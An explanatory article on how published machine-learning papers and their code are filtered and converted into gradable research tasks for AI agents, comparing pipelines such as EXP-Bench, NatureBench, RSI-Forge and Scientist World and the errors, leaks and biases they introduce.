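# Turning published machine-learning papers and their code into gradable research tasks

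## What a gradable research task is and why papers are used to make them

A gradable research task is a piece of research with an answer prepared in advance and a way to score attempts against it. Researchers use these tasks to measure how much research AI agents can do and, increasingly, to train them to do more. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a code editor. Many of the tasks come from published machine-learning papers. For these, the agent repeats work that human researchers have already finished, without being shown the result.

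### Paper, appendix and repository

A typical machine-learning paper proposes a method and runs experiments to compare it with older ones. The main text explains the problem, describes the method in words and equations, and gives the results in tables and figures. The appendix holds the rest, such as training settings, additional experiments and notes on the data. Many authors also release a repository, a folder of code, settings and documentation, usually with a README file that explains how to run the code. Many others release no code, as the organisers of a 2026 reproduction drive complain in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

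This example uses an invented paper that proposes a new loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model's predictions are and that training reduces. The paper's image classifier labels 81.2% of the test images correctly when trained with the usual loss and 83.0% when trained with the new one. The appendix includes the learning rate, the number of passes over the training images, and a statement that both percentages are averages over five runs. The repository has one file with the new loss, a script that trains the model, and a README with the command that runs the script.

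None of this is a task yet, because the abstract gives away the answer and nobody has decided what an agent should do or what would count as success. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, call a paper "almost" a research environment, since it has a problem, a method and results, but only as a record of finished work. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, observe that authors report their final results but often leave out the intermediate steps, and that important details, such as how they prepared the data, are scattered across the paper, the supplement and the code.

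The repository is rarely self-contained software, though it looks closer to a task because someone can in principle run it. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving on published models, lists what a builder must settle before running it: which version of the code to use, which versions of Python and PyTorch are compatible, where the main scripts are, which datasets and pretrained models they need, and which settings produced the reported score. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers may not have specified their library versions and that old libraries can fail on new hardware. Some results also vary from one run to the next.

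### The five parts of a task

Task formats vary, but a task generally has five parts: instructions, materials, a computing environment, a hidden ground truth and a grader. *NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 tasks from Nature-family journals, has a typical layout. The agent can open a folder containing the task description and data, but not a second folder containing the reference answers and scoring program. A separate file defines the software environment.

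For the loss-function paper, the instructions might be to train the classifier with the new loss and write the test accuracy to a file within a set time. The materials are what the agent may start from, which here are the images, the paper with its results blacked out, and perhaps some of the repository.

The computing environment is usually a container, a packaged set of software with fixed versions, so that the same code runs the same way on different machines. Builders usually make one with Docker, listing what to install in a short text file called a Dockerfile. Some builders deliberately leave the environment out. At the hardest level of CORE-Bench, for example, the agent gets only the README and has to install everything itself.

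The ground truth is whatever the grader treats as correct. Here it is a single number, but it can also be a piece of code, a list of requirements or a score to beat. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. A few lines of code can grade a number, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance, which is how far the agent's figure may differ from the reference. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, accept results within 5% of the reference value. For the invented paper, that rule would accept anything from about 78.9% to 87.2%, so an agent that ignored the new loss and reported the old 81.2% would pass.

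The agent is not part of the task, and its score depends on both its language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Kim and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, with two scaffolds. It passed 8.3% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and 35.3% when it could choose its next action and debug its own code. A similar gap appeared in late 2025 on *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard that researchers at Princeton University maintain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the maintainers' own scaffold and 78% with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second figure rose to 95.5% after the maintainers checked the grading by hand and found that most of the agent's apparent failures were grading errors.

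### Five tasks from one paper

The same paper can yield quite different tasks, depending on what the builder hands over and what the builder holds back.

| Kind of task | What the agent gets | What the agent has to do | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The authors' code and data, without the results | Get the code running and report the accuracy | The accuracy from the builder's own successful run of that code |
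| Replication | The paper, without the code | Write the loss and the training code from the description, and obtain the gain | A list of requirements drawn from the paper, including the rise from 81.2% to 83.0% |
| Filling in removed code | The paper, and the repository with the loss function deleted | Write the missing function and run the experiment | The output of the original, complete code |
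| Answering the research question | The question whether this change to the loss raises accuracy, with some starter code | Design and run an experiment, then draw a conclusion | The paper's finding: yes, by 1.8 points |
| Improvement | The problem, the data and a starting solution that scores 81.2% | Find any method that scores higher | A score to beat: the reported 83.0%, or what the new loss reaches when the builder reruns it |

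Different bodies define reproduction and replication differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its two definitions in 2020. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when another team obtains it with the authors' materials, and replicated when another team obtains it with materials it developed independently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves replication for studies that collect new data. By that standard, an agent that rewrote the loss function and tested it on the same images would not have replicated the result. Builders of paper-derived tasks generally follow ACM, using "reproduction" for running the authors' code and "replication" for writing the code anew.

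The distinction matters because an agent can reproduce the 83.0% without understanding the loss function, as long as it installs the software and finds the right command. Replication requires the agent to turn a description into working code, so *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) bars agents from the authors' repositories. Replication also checks the original work, since released code can contain mistakes, as *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) notes.

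Removing some of a repository's code creates a task between reproduction and replication, and removing more makes it harder. Kim and colleagues took 85 functions from the repositories of four papers and varied how many were missing at a time. With one function missing, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models were close to zero. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates are out of date, but the steep drop suggests that replication can be much harder than reproduction.

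In research-question tasks, the agent has more freedom and the ground truth is more debatable. Kon and colleagues supply the question, an outline of the method and a partly masked repository, and they grade the agent's experimental design and code as well as its conclusion. The tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) go further by giving the agent no method, only what earlier work had established and which anomaly remained. The grader then compares the agent's findings with the published ones. The agent can choose its own approach, but only the published outcome counts as correct. If the invented paper's 1.8-point gain were due to luck, an agent that ran a careful experiment and correctly found no gain would lose marks.

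An improvement task avoids that problem in part, because the paper's result serves only as a threshold, which the agent may pass by any permitted means. The choice of threshold matters a good deal. NatureBench uses the published score. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the paper's method inside the task's own environment and uses the score the method reaches there, called the reproduced baseline.

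### Why papers, and what building by hand costs

Siegel and colleagues state that benchmark tasks should be realistically difficult, yet much easier to build than to solve. Papers partly meet this requirement because they address problems that specialists thought worth working on, and the researchers have already done the difficult work and written down what they found. Kon and colleagues report that, with the original code and results at hand, their human reviewers mostly had to do light consistency checks.

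Papers are also attractive because they are plentiful. Lu and colleagues count roughly 9,000 new papers a month in the core AI categories of the preprint server arXiv, of which about 1,500 pass their screening for quality and how much computing they require. A steady supply of recent papers also helps because the answers to any fixed set of tasks end up in later models' training data.

The published results used to grade these tasks are not always right, however. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of those that shared code and data (six of seven) and 33% of those that shared only data (five of fifteen). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies these two rates to a larger body of papers, according to what each one shared,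 and estimates that 64% of papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. The increase is plausible, given how many more authors now release code, but the percentages themselves deserve less trust because the two rates come from so few studies.

Building tasks by hand is slow even when the paper is sound. Testing whether a single paper reproduces can take a few hours, and Siegel and colleagues judged this impractical for about a hundred papers from diverse fields, so they used CodeOcean, a site whose code packages were known to run with little effort. PaperBench covers 20 papers. Writing the list of requirements for each took several weeks, with help from one of the paper's authors, and an expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. Kim and colleagues set up each environment manually and used four papers.

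### A short history

The practice grew out of efforts to check human research. In October 2017 Joelle Pineau and three co-organisers invited students on graduate courses to pick a paper submitted to the ICLR conference and try to obtain its results. McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* compared the student's role to that of an inspector and ruled out a simple pass or fail. Students were to work out which parts of a paper they could reproduce, and how much computing and time that required. The challenge became a regular event, and in 2026 an official track of the NeurIPS conference. The organisers still insist, in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, that reproducibility is not a yes-or-no matter. But a grader has to return a score, so anyone who builds a task from a paper must set rules for much of what the students decided by judgement.

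In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, along with a checklist of details to report. Pineau and colleagues report that a growing share of papers linked to code. This later gave task builders more code to use.

Other researchers tried to extract results from papers automatically. By 2019, researchers were posting over 33,000 machine-learning papers a year on arXiv, and *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) was designed to compile their results into leaderboards. It extracts each result as a record with four fields: task, dataset, metric and value. For the invented paper, the record would be image classification, the name of the image collection, accuracy and 83.0%. AxCell starts from the paper's source files and discards irrelevant tables, such as those that list settings. It then labels each cell in the remaining tables as a dataset, a metric, a model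 or something else, using passages in the text that mention the cell's contents. It estimates which known leaderboard each number belongs to from the surrounding evidence, and drops weak matches and results for other people's models.

AxCell was not accurate enough to run without human review. On one test set it reached an F1 score of 25.8 out of 100 for complete records, against 7.5 for the best earlier system. F1 combines the share of extracted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the system finds. On a larger set AxCell reached 28.7. When the value field was ignored, the score on the first set was 61.9, so much of the difficulty was in matching the right number to the right experiment. The website Papers with Code used AxCell to assist human reviewers. Newer builders need much the same information. The NatureBench pipeline, for example, records the algorithm,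 dataset, metric, best published score and, where there is one, a baseline.

Tasks for agents followed. CORE-Bench set 270 reproduction tasks from 90 papers in 2024, and its maintainers declared it solved in December 2025. PaperBench introduced tasks that required replicating papers from scratch in April 2025, and a month later EXP-Bench used a semi-automated pipeline to draw 461 research-question tasks from 51 papers. In 2026 agents began to do most of the work of building tasks. RSI-Forge produced 210 improvement tasks, and Lu and colleagues released 1,000 tasks as Scientist World, with no human reviewing any paper. The reproducibility challenge now has an automated counterpart too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, was inviting people to have coding agents reproduce the main claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference. By 17 July it had given out all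 750 of its grants of computing credit.

### Who uses the tasks

Evaluators use paper-derived tasks to compare models and follow their progress, usually on public leaderboards such as Princeton's. They also use the tasks to assess safety, because agents that can replicate machine-learning research could speed up AI development. The large AI companies have written frameworks for tracking abilities of this kind. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI propose PaperBench as a measure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

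Developers have also begun to train agents on such tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that made 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks from 100 well-known papers. The pipeline permanently removes a figure that shows results from a paper's PDF. The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce the figure, on a reduced scale if the full experiment would take too long. Lu and colleagues used their environments to train a small model to propose research ideas, using the outcomes of real experiments as the reward. Grading errors do more harm in training, because a model has already learned from the wrong scores by the time someone could correct them by hand, as the Princeton maintainers did with their leaderboard.

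## Choosing papers that can become tasks

Builders reject most papers before they construct anything. Rebuilding an experiment can take hours, so they start with checks that need only the text and leave slower ones, such as installing the code, until fewer papers remain. The filters depend on the kind of task. Most pipelines compared here make improvement tasks, which need a method, a score to beat and an experiment small enough to repeat.

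### The filters and the reasons for them

Task builders usually filter papers by type first. Lu and colleagues, who built Scientist World, use a language model to sort papers into five types, and they keep only those that introduce a method and measure how well it works. They exclude theory, surveys and position papers, new benchmarks and datasets, and papers that report an empirical finding. In their tasks, an agent tries to beat a method's score, and a proof or a survey has no score to beat. A quick first pass labelled about 76% of their pool as method papers, so this filter keeps most machine-learning papers. *NatureBench*, which draws on the natural sciences, also excludes laboratory experiments, hardware work and studies that use machine learning only as an auxiliary tool.

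Many builders also filter for quality. Kon and colleagues look at citation counts and at a repository's stars and forks on GitHub, which show how many users have bookmarked or copied it. These counts take time to build up, so they favour older papers. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) relies on reviewers instead, starting from papers that four leading conferences chose for talks or other distinctions in 2025. Lu and colleagues had the language model MiniMax M2.7 rate each paper from 0 to 100 and kept those rated 75 or more, about a quarter of the pool. The model was given only the first 15,000 characters of each paper, typically the abstract and introduction, so its rating depended more on the paper's presentation than on the full experiments.

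The next requirement is public code and data. A reproduction task is impossible without the authors' code, and for other tasks the code gives the builder a reference to check against. *AutoSOTA* searches each paper for a GitHub link, following project pages where necessary. A language model then reads the abstract, the list of files and the start of the README, and rejects only obvious placeholders, such as a repository where the code is promised for later. Lu and colleagues record whether code exists but do not require it, because their agents can write the method from the paper's description.

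Data is harder to replace. NatureBench requires the complete version that the paper used, downloadable without an application or a login, and rejects papers whose data exceeds 50 gigabytes. The test inputs must also be separable from the reference answers. In RSI-Forge, Wang and colleagues supply each task with code that generates its data.

A script must be able to compute the score for an improvement task. NatureBench accepts only measures that give the same result every time and don't depend on human judgement, an outside service or any part of the paper's own algorithm. It also requires the paper to claim the best published result on a measure of quality, which rules out papers whose main claim concerns speed, cost or interpretability. Wang and colleagues require a measured baseline, room for improvement and a single ranking of solutions. A paper that trades accuracy against memory use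 therefore qualifies only if the task can set a fixed limit on one of them.

Computing cost matters because an agent may run an experiment many times, and an evaluator then repeats the whole task for every model. Garikaparthi and colleagues accept experiments that need no graphics processor (GPU) or at most 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. AutoSOTA drops any paper whose experiment takes more than four GPU-hours to replicate once, a GPU-hour being one GPU running for one hour. Lu and colleagues build the cost into a ranking. Their model rates each paper's quality *q* and the difficulty of reproducing it *r*, both from 0 to 10, and they rank the papers by

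*u* = √((*q*/10) × (1 − *r*/10)).

Half of *r* comes from the model's overall difficulty rating, and the other half comes from the average of its ratings for coding, computing, running time and data. The formula ranks a decent paper that is easy to rebuild above an excellent one that is hard to rebuild. A paper with a quality of 6 and a difficulty of 2 scores 0.69, the same as one with a quality of 8 and a difficulty of 4, but a paper with a quality of 10 and a difficulty of 8 scores only 0.45.

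Licences receive less attention, although Wang and colleagues include permission to redistribute among their six criteria. A builder who publishes a task also distributes material derived from the paper, and free access to a preprint may not include permission to do that.

Publication date matters mainly because a model may have memorised the results of older papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues use papers from 2025 for their benchmark, and Wang and colleagues use only papers from 2026. NatureBench covers 2022 to 2025 as a compromise, since a longer period supplies more papers but also includes older software. Of its 90 tasks, 34 come from 2025 and 11 from 2022.

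Language models now apply most of these filters, with varying amounts of human checking. Lu and colleagues use no human reviewers. Garikaparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 fill in a card for each paper, with fields such as code availability and GPU memory, and checked 100 cards by hand. People then read the shortlist for qualities that are harder to record this way, such as whether the problem leaves room for creative solutions. In the NatureBench pipeline, a second model pass looks for papers that the first wrongly accepted, and a person confirms the major corrections. The second pass covers only accepted papers, so it cannot recover a suitable paper that the first rejected.

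### What the published funnels show

The table gives the counts that five projects have published. The last column divides the final number by the starting number.

| Project | Starting pool | Steps in between | Final number | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NatureBench* | About 5,500 articles of all kinds | About 2,500 research articles; 200 past the filters; 180 with verified data; 160 built as tasks | 90 | 1.6% |
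| Garikaparthi and colleagues (ResearchGym) | 1,387 papers with conference distinctions | 90 on the shortlist | 5 | 0.4% |
| Wang and colleagues (RSI-Forge) | 10,800 preprints | 2,117 eligible; 213 begun | 180 | 1.7% |
| Lu and colleagues (Scientist World) | 124,816 preprints | 33,393 above the quality threshold; 21,354 analysed in detail; 8,987 feasible | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| *AutoSOTA* | 2,347 method papers with usable-looking code | 745 tried | 125 | 5.3% |

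The percentages are a poor guide to how many papers could become tasks, partly because they are calculated from different pools. NatureBench's initial pool of about 5,500 articles includes news and editorials, and counting only research articles raises its yield to 3.6%. AutoSOTA's 2,347 papers had already passed the filters for type and code, which inflates its 5.3% yield.

Some projects also stopped by choice. Wang and colleagues ended their main run once they had 180 tasks, after trying only 213 of the 2,117 eligible papers. About 85% of the papers they tried became tasks. At that rate, all 2,117 would have produced roughly 1,800 tasks, or 17% of the papers screened, ten times the share in the table. This projection assumes that the 213 papers were typical, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts are not an estimate of the yield from all eligible papers.

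Lu and colleagues likewise decided on 1,000 papers and sampled them from the top of their ranking, with quotas for 18 categories so that the largest topics would not crowd out the rest. They left nearly 8,000 feasible papers unused. An earlier step also reflects a budget, since 33,393 papers passed the quality threshold but only 21,354 completed the detailed analysis. (The main text attributes the lower number to the quality and type screens together, but the appendix places the decisive type filter after the analysis.) Garikaparthi and colleagues kept their set small because they preferred depth to broad coverage.

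A more useful figure is the share of papers that get through the expensive stages. Wang and colleagues kept the 85% already mentioned, with up to three repair attempts allowed at each stage. NatureBench kept about 45% of the 200 papers that passed its filters, losing most of the rest in a final round of test runs. AutoSOTA kept 17% of its 745 papers, because the code for most of them either would not install or exceeded the limit of four GPU-hours. Part of this gap probably arises because AutoSOTA has to run the original code, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents write a new version of the experiment to fit a budget, for papers already screened for cost.

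The failure rate for Scientist World is unclear because Lu and colleagues don't report how many papers they abandoned. They selected 1,000 papers and released 1,000 environments. But a build that stays below the required standard either returns to an earlier stage or ends as a failure, and the agents have a label for papers that should not be converted. Perhaps every build eventually passed, after rollbacks in 37% of the environments, or perhaps other feasible papers replaced the failures. A perfect record would be surprising given the losses in the other projects.

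Because that count is missing, their quality figures can't be read as success rates for the conversion. In 99% of the released environments, the rebuilt method came within a set margin of the paper's result. Independent checking agents approved every released environment, but approval was a condition of release.

### What the filters do to the sample

The clearest effect is on the size of the experiments. Lu and colleagues allowed up to 70 GPU-hours for each paper, but the median paper used 0.4. Task builders either leave out papers with large training runs or shrink the experiments. One Scientist World task is based on a paper that trained large image models for 300 passes over the data, and the task's builders reduced the experiment to a small model and 50 classes of images. When domain experts reviewed 90 of Wang and colleagues' tasks and doubted that a task was faithful to its source,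 the reason was often a simplification of this kind. Relying on small experiments limits what evaluators can learn about AI development, where some of the most important experiments are too expensive to repeat. An agent can do well on small tasks by trying dozens of variants, but it can't do that when a single run costs millions of dollars.

Filtering for working code favours authors who document and maintain their repositories. This helps the ground truth, since Gundersen and colleagues could reproduce studies that came with code much more often than those that didn't. But an agent that can install and run the remaining repositories may do much worse on a paper picked at random, judging by AutoSOTA's losses.

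Few negative findings become tasks. NatureBench takes only papers that claim to beat earlier methods, and Lu and colleagues exclude papers whose contribution is an observation. Wang and colleagues reject a task if the rebuilt method fails to outperform the starting solution. This rule is sensible, because without it they would have no direct evidence that anyone can improve on that solution. But it also excludes every method that does not work, even if its failure is instructive. An agent in training will still try many ideas that fail, but it will not see a problem chosen because the right conclusion is that the proposed method brings no gain. Research-question tasks can include such problems, because the agent answers with a conclusion instead of a score.

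The filters also favour goals that a builder can reduce to one number. Scientist World uses an average of 32 metrics in each environment, but a weighted formula combines them into a single score. Lu and colleagues also replace running time with substitutes such as the number of calculations, because the same code runs faster on some machines than on others. Work whose main value is an explanation or a proof has no obvious place in this format.

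The surviving papers still cover many subjects. Wang and colleagues' main set spans 18 fields, with 14 tasks in robotics and only 6 in machine learning itself. Its tasks include proposing molecules that fit a binding site, estimating the weather from partial observations and inferring the boundary of a plasma from magnetic data. This breadth guards against rewarding an agent that knows only the standard problems of machine learning. But it is partly by design, because Wang and colleagues collected papers separately for each field, much as Lu and colleagues used quotas.

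Without such balancing, NatureBench drew 78 of its 90 tasks from three journals. Its builders had chosen ten journals for their relevance to scientific machine learning, and four yielded no tasks. The subjects range from protein biology to physical modelling, but most tasks involve prediction or classification, and most of the source papers adapt an established method to a new scientific setting.

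The number of fields therefore measures the variety of subjects better than the variety of research. The weather and plasma tasks come from different sciences, but in both the agent has to reduce an estimation error that a script can compute. Adding more fields under the same criteria would still exclude theoretical work, null results and large training runs.

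## Extracting the question, the method and the relevant code

Once a paper has passed the filters, the builder has to find the parts of a task: a question the paper answers, a description of the method, the finding, and the code that produced it. These are usually scattered across the paper, its appendix and the repository.

Kon and colleagues used a pipeline to build the research-question tasks of EXP-Bench from 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. OpenAI's o3-mini first extracts the question, the method and the finding from the paper's text, and then an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the relevant code.

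### From the PDF to a question

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which numbers belong to the same row of a table. The pipeline therefore begins by indexing the file. Text recognition software extracts the text, and models that can process images identify the tables, figures and headings. Later steps can then look up a table along with the text that discusses it.

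The language model goes through the indexed paper in several passes, starting with a search for the main findings. Authors often spread a finding over several sections, so the software retrieves related passages from the whole paper and adds them to the model's prompt. For the invented loss-function paper, the main finding would be that the new loss makes the image classifier more accurate.

In the second pass, the model takes each finding and works through the evaluation sections one subsection at a time, labeling each subsection as context or a candidate research question. In the invented paper, a subsection on training settings would be context, and one that compares the two losses would be a candidate question. The pipeline adds the context to later prompts, together with the extracted tables and figures. Kon and colleagues believe this narrow focus helps the model write more accurate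 and detailed tasks, though they don't measure how much each pass contributes.

The model then searches the whole paper again, including the appendix, for conditions that the earlier passes missed. The appendix of the invented paper states that both accuracies are averages over five runs. Without that detail, an agent might train each classifier once and, by chance, find a gain much larger or smaller than 1.8 points.

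### From the question to the code

The agent that looks for the code has a large advantage over the agents that later attempt the task, because it has the complete repository and already knows the question, the method and the expected outcome. Kon and colleagues describe its job as a "constrained search". It only has to find the scripts used to run the original experiment, not invent a new one.

The agent can read PDFs, use a terminal and browse the web. It explores the repository freely, reading the documentation and helper scripts to learn what else the experiment needs, such as a pretrained model to download. It then returns a list of scripts and a short explanation of how to run them. It may use only existing scripts, so the reference solution remains the authors' code.

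The pipeline runs these scripts in a clean container and compares the output with the results expected from the paper. If the run fails, the agent revises its list or looks for other scripts, and the pipeline tries again. When a task has no matching code, a person checks that the question is faithful to the paper, without running anything. Kon and colleagues do not report how many of their tasks lack matching code.

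Once a chain of scripts works, the agent converts it into a written list of requirements. To do this, it traces the code's syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts such as functions, loops and assignments. It moves from one function to the next and describes each step in order, such as loading the settings, building the model, reading the data and computing the score. The list later serves as the standard for judging another agent's code. Finally, the pipeline adds details from the settings files and the README, such as the learning rate, to the task description.

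This division of labour lets a model help build tasks that it cannot solve, because searching for a known result is much easier than producing an unknown one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the code for these tasks, but when Kon and colleagues later tested it with the answers hidden, it completed fewer than 1% of them in full.

But an agent that knows the result may stop at the first scripts that print the right number. In the invented paper's repository, one script might train the classifier with the new loss and reach the reported 83.0%, while another downloads the authors' finished classifier and measures the same 83.0%. Only the first belongs in a task about whether the loss improves training.

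### What a finished task contains

Kon and colleagues introduce their format with a task from the ICLR 2024 paper on MogaNet, a convolutional network for image recognition. As in the other tasks, the agent receives the question, an outline of the method and the repository without the scripts that contain the solution, but it may not open the paper. The hidden reference answer contains a design, the necessary code and a conclusion. The design lists what the experiment varies, holds constant and measures, and the code is given as a diff against the repository the agent received.

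The complete record of another task, from the paper on HEAL, illustrates these parts. HEAL lets vehicles with different sensors combine what they detect, which requires each vehicle's position and heading. The experiment tests how well HEAL works when these are slightly wrong.

| Part of the record | Content in the HEAL task | Given to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does HEAL still detect objects well when random errors affect the vehicles' positions and headings? | Yes |
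| Method | Add errors of different sizes, measure detection, and compare HEAL with systems not designed for such errors | Yes |
| Instructions | Write a script that tests four sizes of position error and four of rotation error, and saves three detection scores for each setting | Yes |
| Repository | HEAL's code without the script that ran this test | Yes |
| Source | The paper's section on quantitative results, and the name of the removed script | No |
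| Design | Dataset and model stay fixed; errors and the way vehicles combine data vary; detection scores are the outcome | No |
| Requirements | 14 steps, each with the matching line numbers in the removed script | No |
| Conclusion | HEAL keeps its state-of-the-art performance despite the errors, thanks to three features of its design | No |

The instructions specify position errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, rotation errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 degrees, and the format of the results file. An agent therefore doesn't have to guess how large a "realistic" error is. But it also has little left to design, even though the benchmark scores experimental design separately.

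The agent's written instructions still left out some information from the code. HEAL's original script pairs each position error with one rotation error, such as 0.2 metres with 0.2 degrees, and tests four combinations for each kind of random noise. The instructions list the error levels but don't specify whether to pair them. In an attempt published by Kon and colleagues, the agent wrote a script that combines every position error with every rotation error, making 16 combinations. Both scripts fit the instructions. The 16-combination version can separate the effects of position and rotation errors, which the original cannot, but it takes four times as many runs.

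The builder derived the 14 requirements from a program, so they include some that the experiment doesn't need. Several do matter to the experiment, such as setting the error levels and computing the scores. Others only reflect how the authors wrote their script, such as saving pictures of the detections at intervals. An agent could answer the question without saving the pictures, but it would miss a requirement.

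### How many tasks a paper yields

EXP-Bench has 461 tasks from 51 papers, or about 9 per paper. The tasks contain 12,737 separately gradable items, or about 28 per task. The version that Kon and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 has the same numbers of tasks and papers. The language models cost roughly $60 per paper on average, or between $6 and $7 per task, mostly because they had to read whole papers and repositories.

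The number of tasks per paper varies widely. The MogaNet paper supplied 16 tasks, HEAL's supplied 5, and a dataset of car designs supplied 2. QuaRot, a method for running language models with less memory, supplied 23. Papers with many separate experiments therefore count for more in the overall score. Tasks from the same paper also share a repository, so an agent that cannot install QuaRot's code may fail up to 23 tasks, or 5% of the benchmark, for that reason alone. As a result, the 461 tasks provide less evidence about an agent than 461 independent tasks would.

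The same caution applies to the 12,737 items. They allow a grader to give partial credit, but many are steps in one program, so an agent that misunderstands an early step may get several later ones wrong.

The pipeline also does little to shrink experiments, because it relies on the authors' existing scripts. One of the 51 papers compares jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get a language model to ignore its safety training. Kon and colleagues drew 12 tasks from this paper and note that its experiments took about 55,000 GPU-hours. In their own tests, an agent had four GPUs for at most 40 minutes, or less than three GPU-hours. With a gap this large, some tasks were probably impossible to finish at full scale, even if each needed only a small part of the paper's experiments.

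### Extraction in a single pass

A much simpler method is to give a language model the start of the paper and have it fill in a form. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* used this method in 2026 for papers from the natural sciences, medicine and related fields. Its software cleans up the paper's text and passes the first 14,000 characters to the model, which returns one record. The software makes only one pass and does not search through code.

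The record has seven fields. The "premise" is what specialists believed before the paper, and the "tension" is the gap or contradiction that led to the study. The other fields cover the motivation, method, experiment, key claims and conclusion. The model extracts one to four key claims per paper. For each claim, it gives the quantity, value and unit, and judges whether a calculation could reproduce it. Under the prompt's rules, the model must not invent numbers and must leave a field empty if the paper doesn't provide the information. The model also classifies the paper's contribution, for instance as explaining a mechanism or overturning a consensus.

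The agent receives only the premise and the tension, while the key claims and conclusion stay hidden as a reference. The builders use the method and experiment fields to reject papers that are purely laboratory work or whose question needs only a single step. They produced 100 tasks from 5,878 papers. They made 70 of the tasks this way, and the other 30 follow the NatureBench method, with an explicit score to improve.

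Extraction in one pass is cheap enough for thousands of papers and doesn't require a repository. It also suits tasks in which the agent chooses its own method, since it doesn't need the paper's learning rate. For the 70 open-ended tasks, the evaluators judge how rigorous and consistent the agent's work is, not whether it agrees with the paper. A mistake in the hidden conclusion therefore matters less than it would in Kon and colleagues' benchmark. A mistake in the premise or the tension is more serious, because the agent would then work on a problem that isn't in the paper.

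The main weakness is the 14,000-character limit, which is only a little over 2,000 words. Many journal articles are more than twice as long, so the limit cuts off their conclusions. The model must then infer the conclusion from the opening pages, where authors tend to state their claims without all the conditions. Many of the journals in this set also print the methods after the main text, so those are cut off too.

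The same limit makes one of the filters hard to understand. The builders use the extracted fields to reject papers without public data, but none of the seven fields covers data availability, and journals usually print that information near the end. The model could sometimes infer it from the description of the experiment. In other cases, the builders must have either found out some other way or not known whether the data was public.

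*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* treats each record as provisional until human raters have checked it, but does not report how they checked the records or how many they changed. It gives an accuracy figure only for the scientific field labels, which a model assigned from the title, abstract and journal. Human reviewers found more than 95% of these labels correct, though the published list still puts a study of fNIRS, which measures brain activity with infrared light, under geophysics. The figure is little evidence of how accurate the tasks are, because naming a paper's field is far easier than stating what was unresolved before it.

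Kon and colleagues' method needs a repository and can only recover experiments whose scripts the authors kept. It also doesn't record what researchers believed beforehand. Because it turns a paper's findings into questions, the answer will often be yes. Two of its questions are whether HEAL remains robust and whether one forecasting method needs less computation than another. An agent that assumed every published method works would reach the right verdict on both without an experiment, though it might miss details in the reference conclusion.

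### What goes wrong

Kon and colleagues list the errors they found while testing the pipeline on real papers, and they changed the pipeline to prevent them. Some of the errors gave away the answer. One extracted question was whether a forecasting method called PDF can achieve "around 34.64% lower MACs" than a rival, which an agent can answer correctly just by agreeing. (MACs are a count of the calculations a model performs.) Another "question" was a statement that a defence against hidden backdoors in models outperforms its competitors.

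The published HEAL record contains a subtler version of this error. The question is whether HEAL remains robust, but the method field includes an instruction to discuss how three features of the design "contribute to HEAL's robustness". This wording presupposes a positive answer, although it leaks no numbers. A search for digits in the question would miss it, and a person comparing the task with the paper might miss it too, because the wording matches the paper.

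Single-pass extraction has the same problem. The prompt in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* includes a warning against restating the conclusion as the tension. But one task's published summary is whether zirconium diffusion in certain alloys "is enhanced rather than sluggish", contrary to an accepted idea. Another is about how to reconcile contradictory findings on climate and migration "by accounting for demographic heterogeneity", which seems to be the solution. If the agents received similar wording, they started with a strong hint. Such leaks are hard to avoid because the model writes the question after reading the answer.

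Other errors concern how the task relates to the repository. One record named a script that didn't exist, and another gave the wrong folder for a script that did. A wrong path is dangerous because the builders use the record to decide which files to remove, so the real solution could remain in the agent's copy. The pipeline also produced an instruction to merge models with a script the agent would not have, and several instructions to analyse tables in the paper, which the agent isn't allowed to open.

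Some requirements were too detailed and others too vague. One specified that an evaluation must run on eight GPUs, although the number of GPUs should not affect the result. Elsewhere the agent had to choose "appropriate" values for the size of a model and its number of layers, although the experiment depended on particular values. Deciding which details matter requires some understanding of the experiment, because copying every setting from the code adds needless requirements and summarising too freely leaves out necessary values.

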